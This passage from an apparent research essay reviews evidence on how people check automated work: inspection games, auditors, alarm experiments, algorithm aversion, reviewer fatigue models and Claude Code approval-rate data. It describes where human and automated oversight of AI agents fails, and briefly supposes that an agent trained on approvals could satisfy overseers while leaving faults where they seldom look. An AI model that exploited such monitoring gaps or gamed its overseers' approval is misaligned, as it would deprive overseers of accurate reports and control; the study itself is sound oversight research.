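Another game in the same paper gives stronger evidence of under-monitoring. In each round, forty players could either decline a gamble and get nothing, or take it for a one-in-ten chance of winning ten points, losing one point otherwise. They could first check whether the gamble would succeed. Checking took away 0.2 points in three rounds out of four and 1.4 in the rest, an average of 0.5. A player who always checked could expect 0.5 points a round, compared with 0.1 for always gambling and zero for always declining.

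Bad luck explains much less here. Over 100 rounds, checking should do better than not checking if the long shot succeeds at least six times, which happens in about 94 percent of sessions. But players checked only 17.7 percent of the time.

In hindsight, checking is never the best choice in this game. If the long shot was going to succeed, the player would have done better to gamble without checking, and if it was going to fail, to decline without checking. Roth and colleagues raised the average payoff from a check from 0.5 to 0.9 points in two ways. When they cut the price of a check to a fifth of the original, checking was still never the best choice in hindsight, and the checking rate rose only to 27.3 percent. When they instead kept the original price and paid a bonus of 0.4 points for every check, the rate rose to 60 percent. The bonus was larger than the price, so checking became the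 best choice in three rounds out of four.

Players also carried over their experience from one version to the next. Everyone played the expensive version first, and 73 percent checked in its opening round. Fewer than half checked in the opening rounds of the two later versions, although they knew a new game had begun.

*The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) found a similar pattern with recommended settings. In two web experiments, one option was labeled the recommended default and protected people from a rare loss. Rejecting it earned them one point more in 90 percent of rounds and ten points less in the rest. People accepted the protective option only 36 percent of the time in the first experiment and 33 percent in the second, where the computer had already selected it for them. Acceptance in the second experiment began at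 90 percent and fell to 38 percent by the third round. In the first, the researchers had expected a gradual decline, but people gave up the protective option within a few rounds.

An overseer of a reliable automated agent is in a similar position to the rental customer. If one action in 500 contains an error, a sample of nine past actions will include an error less than 2 percent of the time. Taken literally, the model predicts almost no checking, however large the loss. That prediction is probably too extreme, because overseers hear about disasters they haven't experienced, and people who learn of a rare event from a description tend to give it too much weight.

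Differences in feedback have the opposite effect. The players saw at once what the other button would have paid, whereas a programmer who skips a check may find out about a silent defect weeks later, or never, and so may have no memory of a loss. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used small stakes and complete, immediate feedback, and many real decisions have neither. I think incomplete feedback should make people neglect rare errors even more, though the games alone can't settle this.

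### Inspecting someone who can react

The contracts and long shots in these games did not change because someone checked them. An inspector of people faces someone who can anticipate the inspection, and game theorists study this with the inspection game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer, at the same moment, chooses whether to inspect. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, used these payoffs, in points:

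| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Employer inspects | Employer 30, employee 20 | Employer 10, employee 15 |
| Employer does not inspect | Employer 45, employee 20 | Employer 5, employee 35 |

An inspection costs the employer 15 points and lets the employer withhold the 20-point wage if the employee shirked. No pair of fixed choices is stable. An employee who expects an inspection will work, but the employer then gains nothing by inspecting. Once the employer stops, the employee does better to shirk. If the two play only once, the only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

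The employee gets 20 points for working. For shirking, the employee gets 15 points if the employer inspects and 35 if not. If the employer inspects with probability P, the employee gets 15P + 35(1 − P) on average by shirking, which equals 20 when P is 0.75. If the employee shirks with probability S, the employer expects 30 − 20S from inspecting and 45 − 40S from not inspecting, and these are equal when S is also 0.75. In equilibrium, therefore, employers inspect three-quarters of the time and employees shirk equally often.

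In equilibrium, each side's odds depend on the other side's payoffs, so lowering the cost of inspection would reduce shirking without changing how often employers inspect. If an inspection cost five points instead of 15, employers would still inspect 75 percent of the time, but employees would shirk only 25 percent of the time.

Nosenzo and colleagues had 17 pairs of people play this game at the University of Nottingham. Each pair stayed together for at least 70 rounds. Employers inspected 70 percent of the time, close to the prediction, but employees shirked only 46 percent of the time.

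At that rate of shirking, the employers seem to have inspected far too much. An employer who inspects earns an average of 0.54 × 30 + 0.46 × 10 = 20.8 points a round, while one who doesn't earns 0.54 × 45 + 0.46 × 5 = 26.6. The p × d × L rule leads to the same conclusion. An inspection has a 46 percent chance of saving 20 points, so it saves 9.2 points on average, but it uses up 15.

But this calculation assumes that employees would keep shirking 46 percent of the time if nobody inspected them. An employee who is sure of escaping inspection earns 35 points by shirking and 20 by working. Because employers kept the same partner for 70 rounds or more, an inspection may earn back the points spent on it by discouraging later shirking. The employers averaged 22.82 points a round, above the 15 they would expect in the equilibrium. An employer who gave up inspecting would beat that average only if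 shirking stayed below about 55 percent. The experiment didn't make any employers stop inspecting, so nobody knows whether shirking would have stayed that low.

Nosenzo and colleagues show that patient players could, in theory, do better than the equilibrium. The employer would never inspect and would tolerate shirking every few rounds, and the employee would work in the other rounds to avoid a return to the equilibrium. The pairs in the experiment fell well short of this. Inspection may have deterred some shirking, but rewards did so more profitably. When employers could reward employees without having to inspect them, inspections fell to 32 percent, shirking fell to 15 percent, and employers earned about 33 points a round.

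In Dittrich and Kocher's (2011) *Monitoring and Pay*, employers offered contracts that set a wage and a probability of monitoring, and employees then chose how hard to work. Employers paid more and monitored less than the theory predicts for selfish players. Contracts with no monitoring did particularly badly, while a low probability of monitoring was quite effective.

Deterrence is the part of this research that applies least well to automated agents. An autopilot fails just as often when nobody is watching. An AI agent might behave differently if its instructions mention a reviewer, and its developers might retrain it using the errors that overseers find, but neither effect is guaranteed. If an agent doesn't respond to inspection, a check is worthwhile only when it saves more than it costs, so a check that costs 15 points and saves 9.2 isn't worth making.

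The game also leaves out an important reason to inspect an agent's work, which is that inspection is often the only way to learn how many errors the agent makes. Employers in the game could tell from their own payoffs whether the employee had shirked, so they inspected only to withhold the wage.

### Auditors who find nothing

In these games, people lose a few points when they make a check that finds nothing, but at work they may also get a poor appraisal. Auditors examine companies' accounts for misstatements, whether honest errors or fraud, and their profession expects them to follow up warning signs, or red flags. Most red flags have innocent explanations. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) explains that an auditor who investigates one may exceed the time budget, delay other work and annoy the client.

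Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found that superiors rewarded audit staff whose extra scrutiny uncovered a misstatement and marked down staff whose scrutiny was just as appropriate but uncovered nothing. This is an outcome effect, in which people judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. According to Schaefer and Brazel, in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, the effect appeared even when the superior had followed the extra work and approved it.

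The gap in ratings has proved hard to remove. In a replication, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found it in three studies. The gap did not shrink when the audit's budget file formally attributed the overspending to justified scrutiny.

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute that the gap is a penalty. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the effect of investigating from the effects of finding a misstatement and going over budget. Supervisors rated auditors higher if they found a misstatement, but did not mark down those who found nothing, even when they went over budget.

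Both groups agree that finding something earns an auditor a better rating. They disagree about whether an auditor who investigates and finds nothing ends up worse off than one who never investigates, and the answer determines whether the ratings discourage checking. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, describes how firms rank auditors with similar experience against one another to decide on raises and promotions. So even without a penalty for finding nothing, an auditor could be ranked lower because a colleague who checked just as sensibly happened to find a misstatement.

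The obvious remedy, rewarding sensible checks that find nothing, made auditors less likely to act on a later red flag in an experiment by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer. All 112 auditors read that they had recently done some appropriate but fruitless scrutiny, for which half had received a good evaluation and half a middling one. They then reviewed a client whose sales were growing while other measures, such as its number of customers, were falling. The auditors with the good evaluation recognised that the severe discrepancies didn't fit the client's account, but they were less willing than the others to tell their manager about them.

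A questionnaire suggested that these auditors saw the good evaluation as luck and did not want to take the same risk again. In a second experiment, NC State reports, accounting graduate students, who had not yet learned what to expect from a supervisor, followed up more red flags after receiving the reward, while professionals again followed up fewer. In a third, students found and investigated more red flags when they heard that their supervisor consistently supported appropriate scrutiny even if it was fruitless. One unexpected reward may have little effect on people whose years of experience have taught them to expect the opposite.

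Auditors have few successful checks to offset the fruitless ones. In the experiment with 112 auditors, 26 percent had never detected a material misstatement. Overseers of automated agents may have even fewer successes. In the earlier example, where one action in 500 contains an error and the overseer catches half, only one check in a thousand finds an error, yet on average each check is worth twice the time it takes. A manager who looks only at results will see 999 wasted minutes for every useful one. None of these studies involved an automated agent, but the outcome effect depends on how managers judge checkers, so it could easily affect people who oversee agents too.

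### Inspectors who come back

Auditors may hold back because of how others judge them. Even when inspections happen on schedule, repetition can also make them less thorough. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) compared Florida restaurant inspectors on their first visit to a restaurant with inspectors who had been there before. After adjusting for how strict each inspector was, they found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

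The returning inspector recorded about 85 to 88 violations for every 100 that the newcomer recorded. Both inspectors visited the restaurant, so the checking rate had not changed. Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. If so, the detection rate fell.

It may be reasonable to pay somewhat less attention after a clean inspection. The newcomer's extra findings show that violations remained, but not whether they were worth the time to find, because a violation can be as minor as a cracked tile or as serious as a broken refrigerator.

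Jin and Lee also found that restaurants concentrate on complying with whatever their particular inspector cares about. A returning inspector may therefore see a kitchen that has improved mainly where that inspector looks. An agent that stays the same from one task to the next can't adapt to its overseers in this way, but an agent could if its developers train it on those overseers' approvals, because the training would favour work that satisfies them, even if it has faults in places they don't usually check.

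Inspectors can lose attention even if the restaurant doesn't respond to them, so this effect seems more likely to carry over to people checking automated agents. A programmer who reviews the same agent's work every day may look less closely than a colleague who sees it for the first time. The Florida figures can't be used to estimate how much less, because inspectors may return to a restaurant only after months, while a programmer may return to an agent within minutes.

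### When someone else is checking too

Organisations replace an inspector with a fresh one, and they also add a second checker alongside the first, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. If two people each catch half the errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they should catch 75 percent. But each may relax because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. If each then catches only 30 percent, the pair catches 51 percent, which is barely more than the 50 percent one careful person catches alone and takes twice the work.

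Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, found that people who supervised an automated system with a second person cross-checked it less than those who had sole responsibility for it.

People can miss more defects when a robot has inspected the same item first. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to look for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people who worked after the robot. Both groups searched almost the whole of every board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suspect that people who worked with the robot looked at the boards with less attention, a problem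 that a record of where they looked, or for how long, would not have revealed.

The robot may still have been worth having. Suppose it catches 80 percent of defects, and people catch the rest at the rates in the experiment. A person alone would miss 16 percent of all defects, while the person and robot together would miss about 7 percent. An employer who assumed that people stay as alert with the robot as they are alone would expect the pair to miss only about 3 percent.

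This finding applies to AI agents more directly than the inspection game does, because it depends only on how a person reacts to a machine. A programmer may read code less attentively after an automated reviewer has passed it. Some of this drop in attention is sensible, since the reviewer has removed some errors and so lowered p. But if the reviewer and the coding agent run on the same language model, they may well overlook the same errors, and then the reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the code is free of the defects the programmer most needs to find.

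## When do people check more than they need to, and what does it cost?

An overseer can waste effort by inspecting outputs that are almost certainly fine, or by redoing work that a machine would have done better. Players of the text-message game and employers in the inspection game seemed to check more often than their payoffs justified, but none of them were supervising a machine. The most useful evidence on automated systems comes from experiments on alarms, because the researchers set a penalty for each error and measured how much work people gave up to check.

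### Checking alarms that are probably false

When faults are rare, most of the warnings from even a fairly good alarm are false. For example, an alarm might go off for 80 percent of faulty items and 40 percent of sound ones. If five items in 100 are faulty, it will go off about 42 times, and only four of those warnings will be true. People who work with such an alarm may start to ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

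*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 students used an alarm like this. Each student ran a simulated chemical plant, deciding whether to send containers back for rework while doing sums to order supplies. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty across five groups, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of alarms were true. The students practised on 100 containers and then saw the alarm's real error rates, so they knew roughly how likely an alarm was to be true before they investigated it.

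In the first experiment, the students had no way to investigate the alarms. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of the alarms.

The second experiment added a check that took about eight seconds and always showed whether the container was faulty. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Students in the 10-percent group checked nearly every alarm, although nine in ten checks only confirmed that the alarm was false. Manzey and colleagues describe the behavior of the groups with unreliable alarms as a sort of "over-checking". They had expected little checking at either extreme, because ignoring an alarm in the 10-percent group is as likely to be a mistake as obeying one in the 90-percent group. In the 90-percent group, the most common response was to obey without checking, as they had expected.

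Their points system allows a rough test of that description. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so correcting a mistake gained four. In the 10-percent group, a student who would otherwise have ignored the alarm corrected a mistake in one check out of ten, for an average gain of 0.4 points per check. Students in the first experiment who had unreliable alarms sent about 75 supply orders in 13 minutes, at 1.5 points each, so they could earn about 1.15 points from orders in the eight seconds a check took. By this estimate, each check lost the student nearly three times as many points as it gained.

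The students' actual losses were smaller. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students who could check sent about 14 fewer orders per 100 containers than those who couldn't, and so lost 21 points. Checking all 42 alarms in the 10-percent group would catch four faults and earn 16 points more than ignoring every alarm. If that group lost the average number of orders, it finished about five points worse off, out of roughly 280, so these students probably checked slightly too much. In the 30-percent group, about 14 alarms per 100 containers were true, so checking every alarm gained about 56 points, which more than made up for the lost orders.

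Students checked only a little less in the third experiment, when a second reading nearly doubled the time a check took, to about 14 seconds. Giving them another task in the fourth experiment reduced checking more. Students in the 10-percent group now ignored most alarms, though those in the 30-percent group still checked more often than not. Some of the earlier checking may have filled spare time, as it did for the student in Senders's laboratory who watched the remaining dials more often when one failed.

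The students also seem to have considered a missed fault worse than an unnecessary rework, although the points system penalised both equally. The story about a chemical plant may have encouraged this, or people may mind a mistake less when they made it by following a machine's advice. In a real plant, a missed fault often does far more harm than a false alarm, so an operator could easily be right to check every alarm.

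### Giving up on a machine after it errs

Some overseers go further than checking and do the work by hand. This is called disuse when the automation would have done the job better. Forecasting researchers call the same reluctance to use automation "algorithm aversion."

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well students had done on a business degree. Participants then bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, which were their own in most of the experiments. Before choosing, some of them watched the model make forecasts and saw how far off each one was. The model was more accurate than the people in every experiment. In the first, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves.

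People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even though 83 percent of those who saw both the model's and a person's forecasts had seen the model do better. Seeing the person's larger errors did not reduce their willingness to bet on the person in the same way.

Some people still bet on the model after seeing its errors. In the largest experiment, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Among those who thought the model would get more ranks exactly right than they would, 63 percent bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55 percent if they had.

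People who had watched the model make forecasts still overestimated it. They expected it to place about 15 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen no forecasts expected 30. It placed six correctly. Watching the model made people's expectations more accurate but their choices worse. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.75 among people who had seen no forecasts and 3.36 among those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own. Both groups' average confidence in their own forecasts was about 2.9.

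The participants in these experiments had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, and they could not check any of them. The experiments therefore show reluctance to use a machine, not excessive checking. But an overseer who reacts to errors in this way may overestimate p and therefore also check too much.

Later research has narrowed the finding. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that earlier tests of mistrust of algorithms gave mixed results, and that the influential evidence for aversion concerns people who have just seen an algorithm err. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that such resistance varies with context, is changing quickly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. A second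 meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covered more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan, it found that people tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment.

How obvious an error is also matters. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, presented by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman at a 2026 conference, describes four experiments on mistakes that even a non-expert recognises with confidence. These mistakes put people off more than equally large ones that were harder to spot, and the researchers think they contributed to the aversion in a direct replication of an influential earlier study. Participants also avoided another person who made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm. If overseers judge agents this way, they will tend to check too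 much when an agent makes obvious but harmless mistakes and too little when its defects are hard to notice.

People may also react to errors less sharply than the word "aversion" suggests. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

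| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool keeps failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is 50 cents times the success rate. Bids were low even when the tool had done well, and each further error lowered them by less than it lowered the calculated value. The low bids were not necessarily a mistake, because participants had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted their own skill, or disliked gambling. Errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones, although the researchers had expected them to.

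Outside the laboratory, many people say errors barely affect their trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them chatbot users, about false but plausible answers. Of the respondents, 49 percent said such answers had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a minor drop and 31 percent a significant loss. Some said they adjusted their trust to the stakes, which is close to following the p × d × L rule.

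People can also reject good advice for reasons other than aversion to algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 45.1 percent of a sample of the general public, and 44.4 percent of a sample at the United States Military Academy, failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm. The researchers caution that some may have been confident in their first answer. If so, they may not have checked the advice at all.

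### Keeping control for its own sake

People may also keep a task for themselves because they like being in charge of it. When participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments were equally confident in the model and the person, most bet on the person. They also seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, though that comparison is between separate experiments.

A follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This may not work everywhere, since *Algorithm Aversion Persists* (Kilburn and Jackson, 2025) found that letting people customise a decision aid had no significant effect on their trust in it, while prior experience lowered trust. The two results are compatible if a little control makes people willing to use a machine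 without making them trust it more.

The rule for a single check can also include the value the overseer places on being in charge, v. A check is then worth making when p × d × L + v > c. By this rule, a programmer who enjoys reading an agent's code may be right to check it, though an employer who gets nothing from v would think the programmer checks too much.

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, measured how often people want to keep some control even when they trust an AI system. They recruited 56 people at a university in Milan, mostly computer science students. Each participant watched seven short videos, answered a question about the order of events in each, and then inspected an answer that supposedly came from an AI system. Participants then rated their trust in the system from 0 to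 4 and chose whether, to summarise a similar video in future, they would reject the system's help, use it but verify the result, or delegate the task fully.

Over the 392 trials, participants chose verification in 58.7 percent, rejection in 29.1 percent and full delegation in 12.2 percent. Their choices followed their trust, but only loosely:

| Trust rating | Reject | Use and verify | Delegate fully |
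|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 88 | 84 | 3 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Chiatti and colleagues count ratings of 3 and 4 as high trust. In 79.3 percent of those trials, participants kept control by verifying or rejecting. Even at the highest rating, they verified more often than they delegated.

This could be excessive checking or prudence, and the study can't distinguish them because it had no standard for weighing the effort of checking against the harm from errors. A check can be worthwhile even when trust is high. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that a summary is right, and a two-minute check would certainly reveal any error. The check is worth making if an error would waste more than 40 minutes. A student revising for an exam from a summarised lecture might well check the summary, while someone who wants the gist of a cookery video probably shouldn't bother.

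The choices were also hypothetical. Nobody had to carry out the verification they chose, and choosing it took no more effort than choosing to delegate. "Verification" could mean anything from glancing at one scene to watching the whole video again. The claim that users give AI agents less latitude than the agents can handle has a similar problem, because checking an agent's work can be worthwhile even when the agent is able to do the task.

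Participants who saw deliberately planted errors were less willing to delegate, with odds about a sixth of those for other participants after adjusting for trust and other differences. Only 13 people saw these errors, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It makes sense that they were less willing, because the answers they saw were worse.

Over-checking is best documented where checks are easy, where people have recently seen errors, or where they value control for itself. The evidence on easy checks is the most direct, because the alarm experiments recorded actual checks and what people gave up to make them. The evidence on recent errors and control is mostly about whether people use a machine at all, and less about how closely they inspect its work.

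### How more checking can catch less

Unnecessary checks take time, and they may also use up attention that the overseer needs for the important ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for a coding agent that asks a person to approve some of its actions. The reviewer's detection rate after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every harmful action until the number of requests reaches C. After that, each additional request lowers the detection rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20 percent.

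Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. The tool can ask about only the riskiest-looking actions or cast a wider net. In this invented example, the harmful actions are spread evenly through the requests:

| Requests | Harmful actions among them | Average detection rate | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
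| 50 | 8 | 87% | 7.0 |
| 100 | 9 | 56% | 5.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 38% | 3.8 |

The best of these settings is 50 requests. At 100, the reviewer sees one more harmful action but misses more of the other eight because of the extra requests. Asking about every action catches fewer harmful actions than asking about 25, and takes eight times as many checks.

In the example, the number of harmful actions caught falls because the extra requests are mostly harmless and arrive mixed in with the dangerous ones. Fatigue alone would make the number rise more slowly, but it wouldn't make it fall. If the tool chose at random which actions to send for review, each request would be equally likely to be harmful, and even a tired reviewer would catch a few more by continuing. A reviewer who could save up the requests and read the riskiest first would avoid much of the decline, but an agent that needs permission to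 continue can't always wait.

Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions, which fixed rules and a language model had scored for risk. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64 percent of the actions to the reviewer and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Doubling the capacity to 50 raised the best share to send to 72 percent. The collection was deliberately difficult, and Turan had labelled about two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or blocking, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work.

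Turan says the curve is a modelling result, not a finding about people. It follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and nobody fitted the formula's numbers to real reviewers. The students in the alarm experiments showed no such collapse. Those in the 10-percent group checked nearly every alarm and still decided correctly on 98 percent of them. But their sessions were short and each check gave a clear answer, whereas a programmer may spend an afternoon reading code in which an error is hard to see. To find out whether there is a peak for that programmer, and where, researchers would have to vary the number of requests and measure how many harmful actions people catch.

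## How do people supervise AI agents in everyday work?

People who use AI agents at work mostly decide for themselves how much to check, whereas the students in the spacecraft and alarm experiments had instructions to follow. Workers often make this decision under a deadline and may never learn whether they chose well. The companies that make agents log what users click, but these logs don't record users' reasons. Researchers also interview and survey users, who can give reasons but may misremember or describe themselves too favourably.

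Much of the log evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that the agent asked permission by default before changing any file or running any shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), and that this was still the default when the company launched an alternative in March 2026. Many users turned the prompts off.

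### What the logs record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

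Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, by letting the agent run and stopping it when it goes wrong instead of approving each action. Someone who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one at the prompt.

That explanation is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence of close monitoring. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they already had enough help. If the same mix holds for experienced users, they step in with context or corrections in only about three turns out of 100. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which give them more time to interrupt. If their turns last nearly twice as long as a beginner's, they interrupt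 no more often per minute of work.

People are also less involved in harder tasks. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. Errors are probably more likely on complex tasks, which is a reason to check them more. But these tasks also have more steps, so approving every step takes longer, and people may review the finished work where Anthropic can't see it.

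Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for a whole task. About 62 percent of users had either bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

By June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had also created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

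Because of these exemptions, the 97 percent approval rate covers only the prompts that users haven't switched off. A session with checks off produces no prompts, so the least patient users contribute little to the figure. Users who click "don't ask again" stop getting prompts for commands they trust, so the remaining requests should be riskier.

### What a high approval rate can mean

Suppose users refuse 30 of every 1,000 requests, which gives an approval rate of 97 percent. These invented cases all fit:

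| Bad requests per 1,000 | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Detection rate | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 200 | 30 | 0 | 15% | 170 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 0% | 2 |

In the top row, users read everything and make no mistakes. In the middle row, the agent makes many bad requests and users miss most of them. In the bottom row, users' checks are useless, but this does little harm because the agent almost never makes a bad request. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many requests were bad and which ones users refused.

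Automated reviewers approve nearly everything too. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an optional mode in which a second agent reviews requests in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this second agent approves around 99 percent of them. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, says its own reviewer blocks around 4 percent of the actions it examines. The three companies' figures cover different requests, so they can't show whether people or programs are stricter. But programs don't get bored, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of boredom.

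Anthropic takes the contrast with plans as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That may be right, but a plan also gives users more to object to. If a plan contains 16 separate choices, and a user has a 3 percent chance of objecting to each one, the user will reject 39 percent of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Users can also reject a harmless plan because they want a different approach. Still, people who reject two plans in five are not approving everything automatically.

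Reviewing a plan may also be a better use of effort than reviewing permission prompts. One wrong choice in a plan can spoil an hour of the agent's work, while reading the plan may take a minute. Many permission prompts concern a small step that the user could undo later. Someone who reads plans closely and approves most prompts with little scrutiny could be following the p × d × L rule quite well.

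### Trust, results or habit

Users may approve so much because they have learned, correctly, that the agent is usually right. A few hundred uneventful sessions are good evidence that errors are rare in ordinary work. The damage from an error is often small too. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8 percent of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reading an edit in advance is seldom worth the interruption when undoing it takes seconds.

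Users may instead have moved their checking from the steps to the results. Software suits this approach because a programmer can run the code, test it and compare it with the old version before releasing it. Anthropic's engineers have gone a long way in this direction. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a team that aims to minimize human review time without raising the number of incidents or reverts (changes that someone has to undo). This goal nearly defines the right amount of checking, but a defect that nobody has noticed causes neither an incident nor a revert, so a team could cut its reviews too far before either number rose.

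Habit or fatigue could also explain these approvals. Anthropic favours this explanation for the 97 percent figure, suggesting that many users approve by reflex. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an approval rate of 93 percent. If both figures count the same thing, the share of refusals fell by more than half within five months. People may have grown more careless, but the agent may also have improved, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed.

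In February, Anthropic described the growing use of auto-approve as an accumulation of trust, and in August it described the high approval rate as a reflex. Both can be true, because people who turn prompts off may differ from people who keep them and stop reading. But both descriptions support giving more freedom to an agent that Anthropic sells. Researchers can't distinguish trust from reflex using usage logs. They have to plant a bad request and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic did this with paid testers, and most of them approved a dangerous command.

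### Default settings and the users who stay

Approval prompts are on by default for new users. Some would have preferred auto-approve from the first day but hadn't found the setting or hadn't bothered to change it. As they change it, the auto-approve rate rises, though their opinion of the agent may not have changed. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the increase may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences.

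The people who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic's comparison, published on 18 February 2026, covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions required an average of about five a day, including weekends.

If cautious users quit sooner, the auto-approve rate can double without anyone changing their habits. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve and 800 never do. At session 750, 100 of the auto-approvers are still using the agent, but only 150 of the others are, perhaps because the prompts annoyed them or the agent worked badly on their projects. Auto-approvers would then make up 40 percent of the remaining users, up from 20 percent. Real users probably do change as they gain experience, but comparing new users with experienced ones overstates the change if cautious users are more likely to quit. Researchers could separate the two effects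 by following the same people from their first session.

### Whether users hold agents back

Anthropic argued in February that users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because it rose steadily, without jumping when new models came out, Anthropic infers that the models could already have worked for longer than people let them.

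It also cites METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this isn't directly comparable with its turn lengths, because METR measured how long the task would take a human and the test had no real consequences.

A 50 percent success rate is also a reason to check. Suppose accepting a failed task wastes an hour and a check finds half of the failures. Each check is then worth up to 15 minutes of the user's time.

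Anthropic's data on its own staff are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, so the fall doesn't show that the earlier interventions were unnecessary.

The company also opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This conclusion doesn't depend on the overhang. In Turan's model, a reviewer who tires catches fewer harmful actions when asked about every action than when asked about a selection.

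### What overseers say they do

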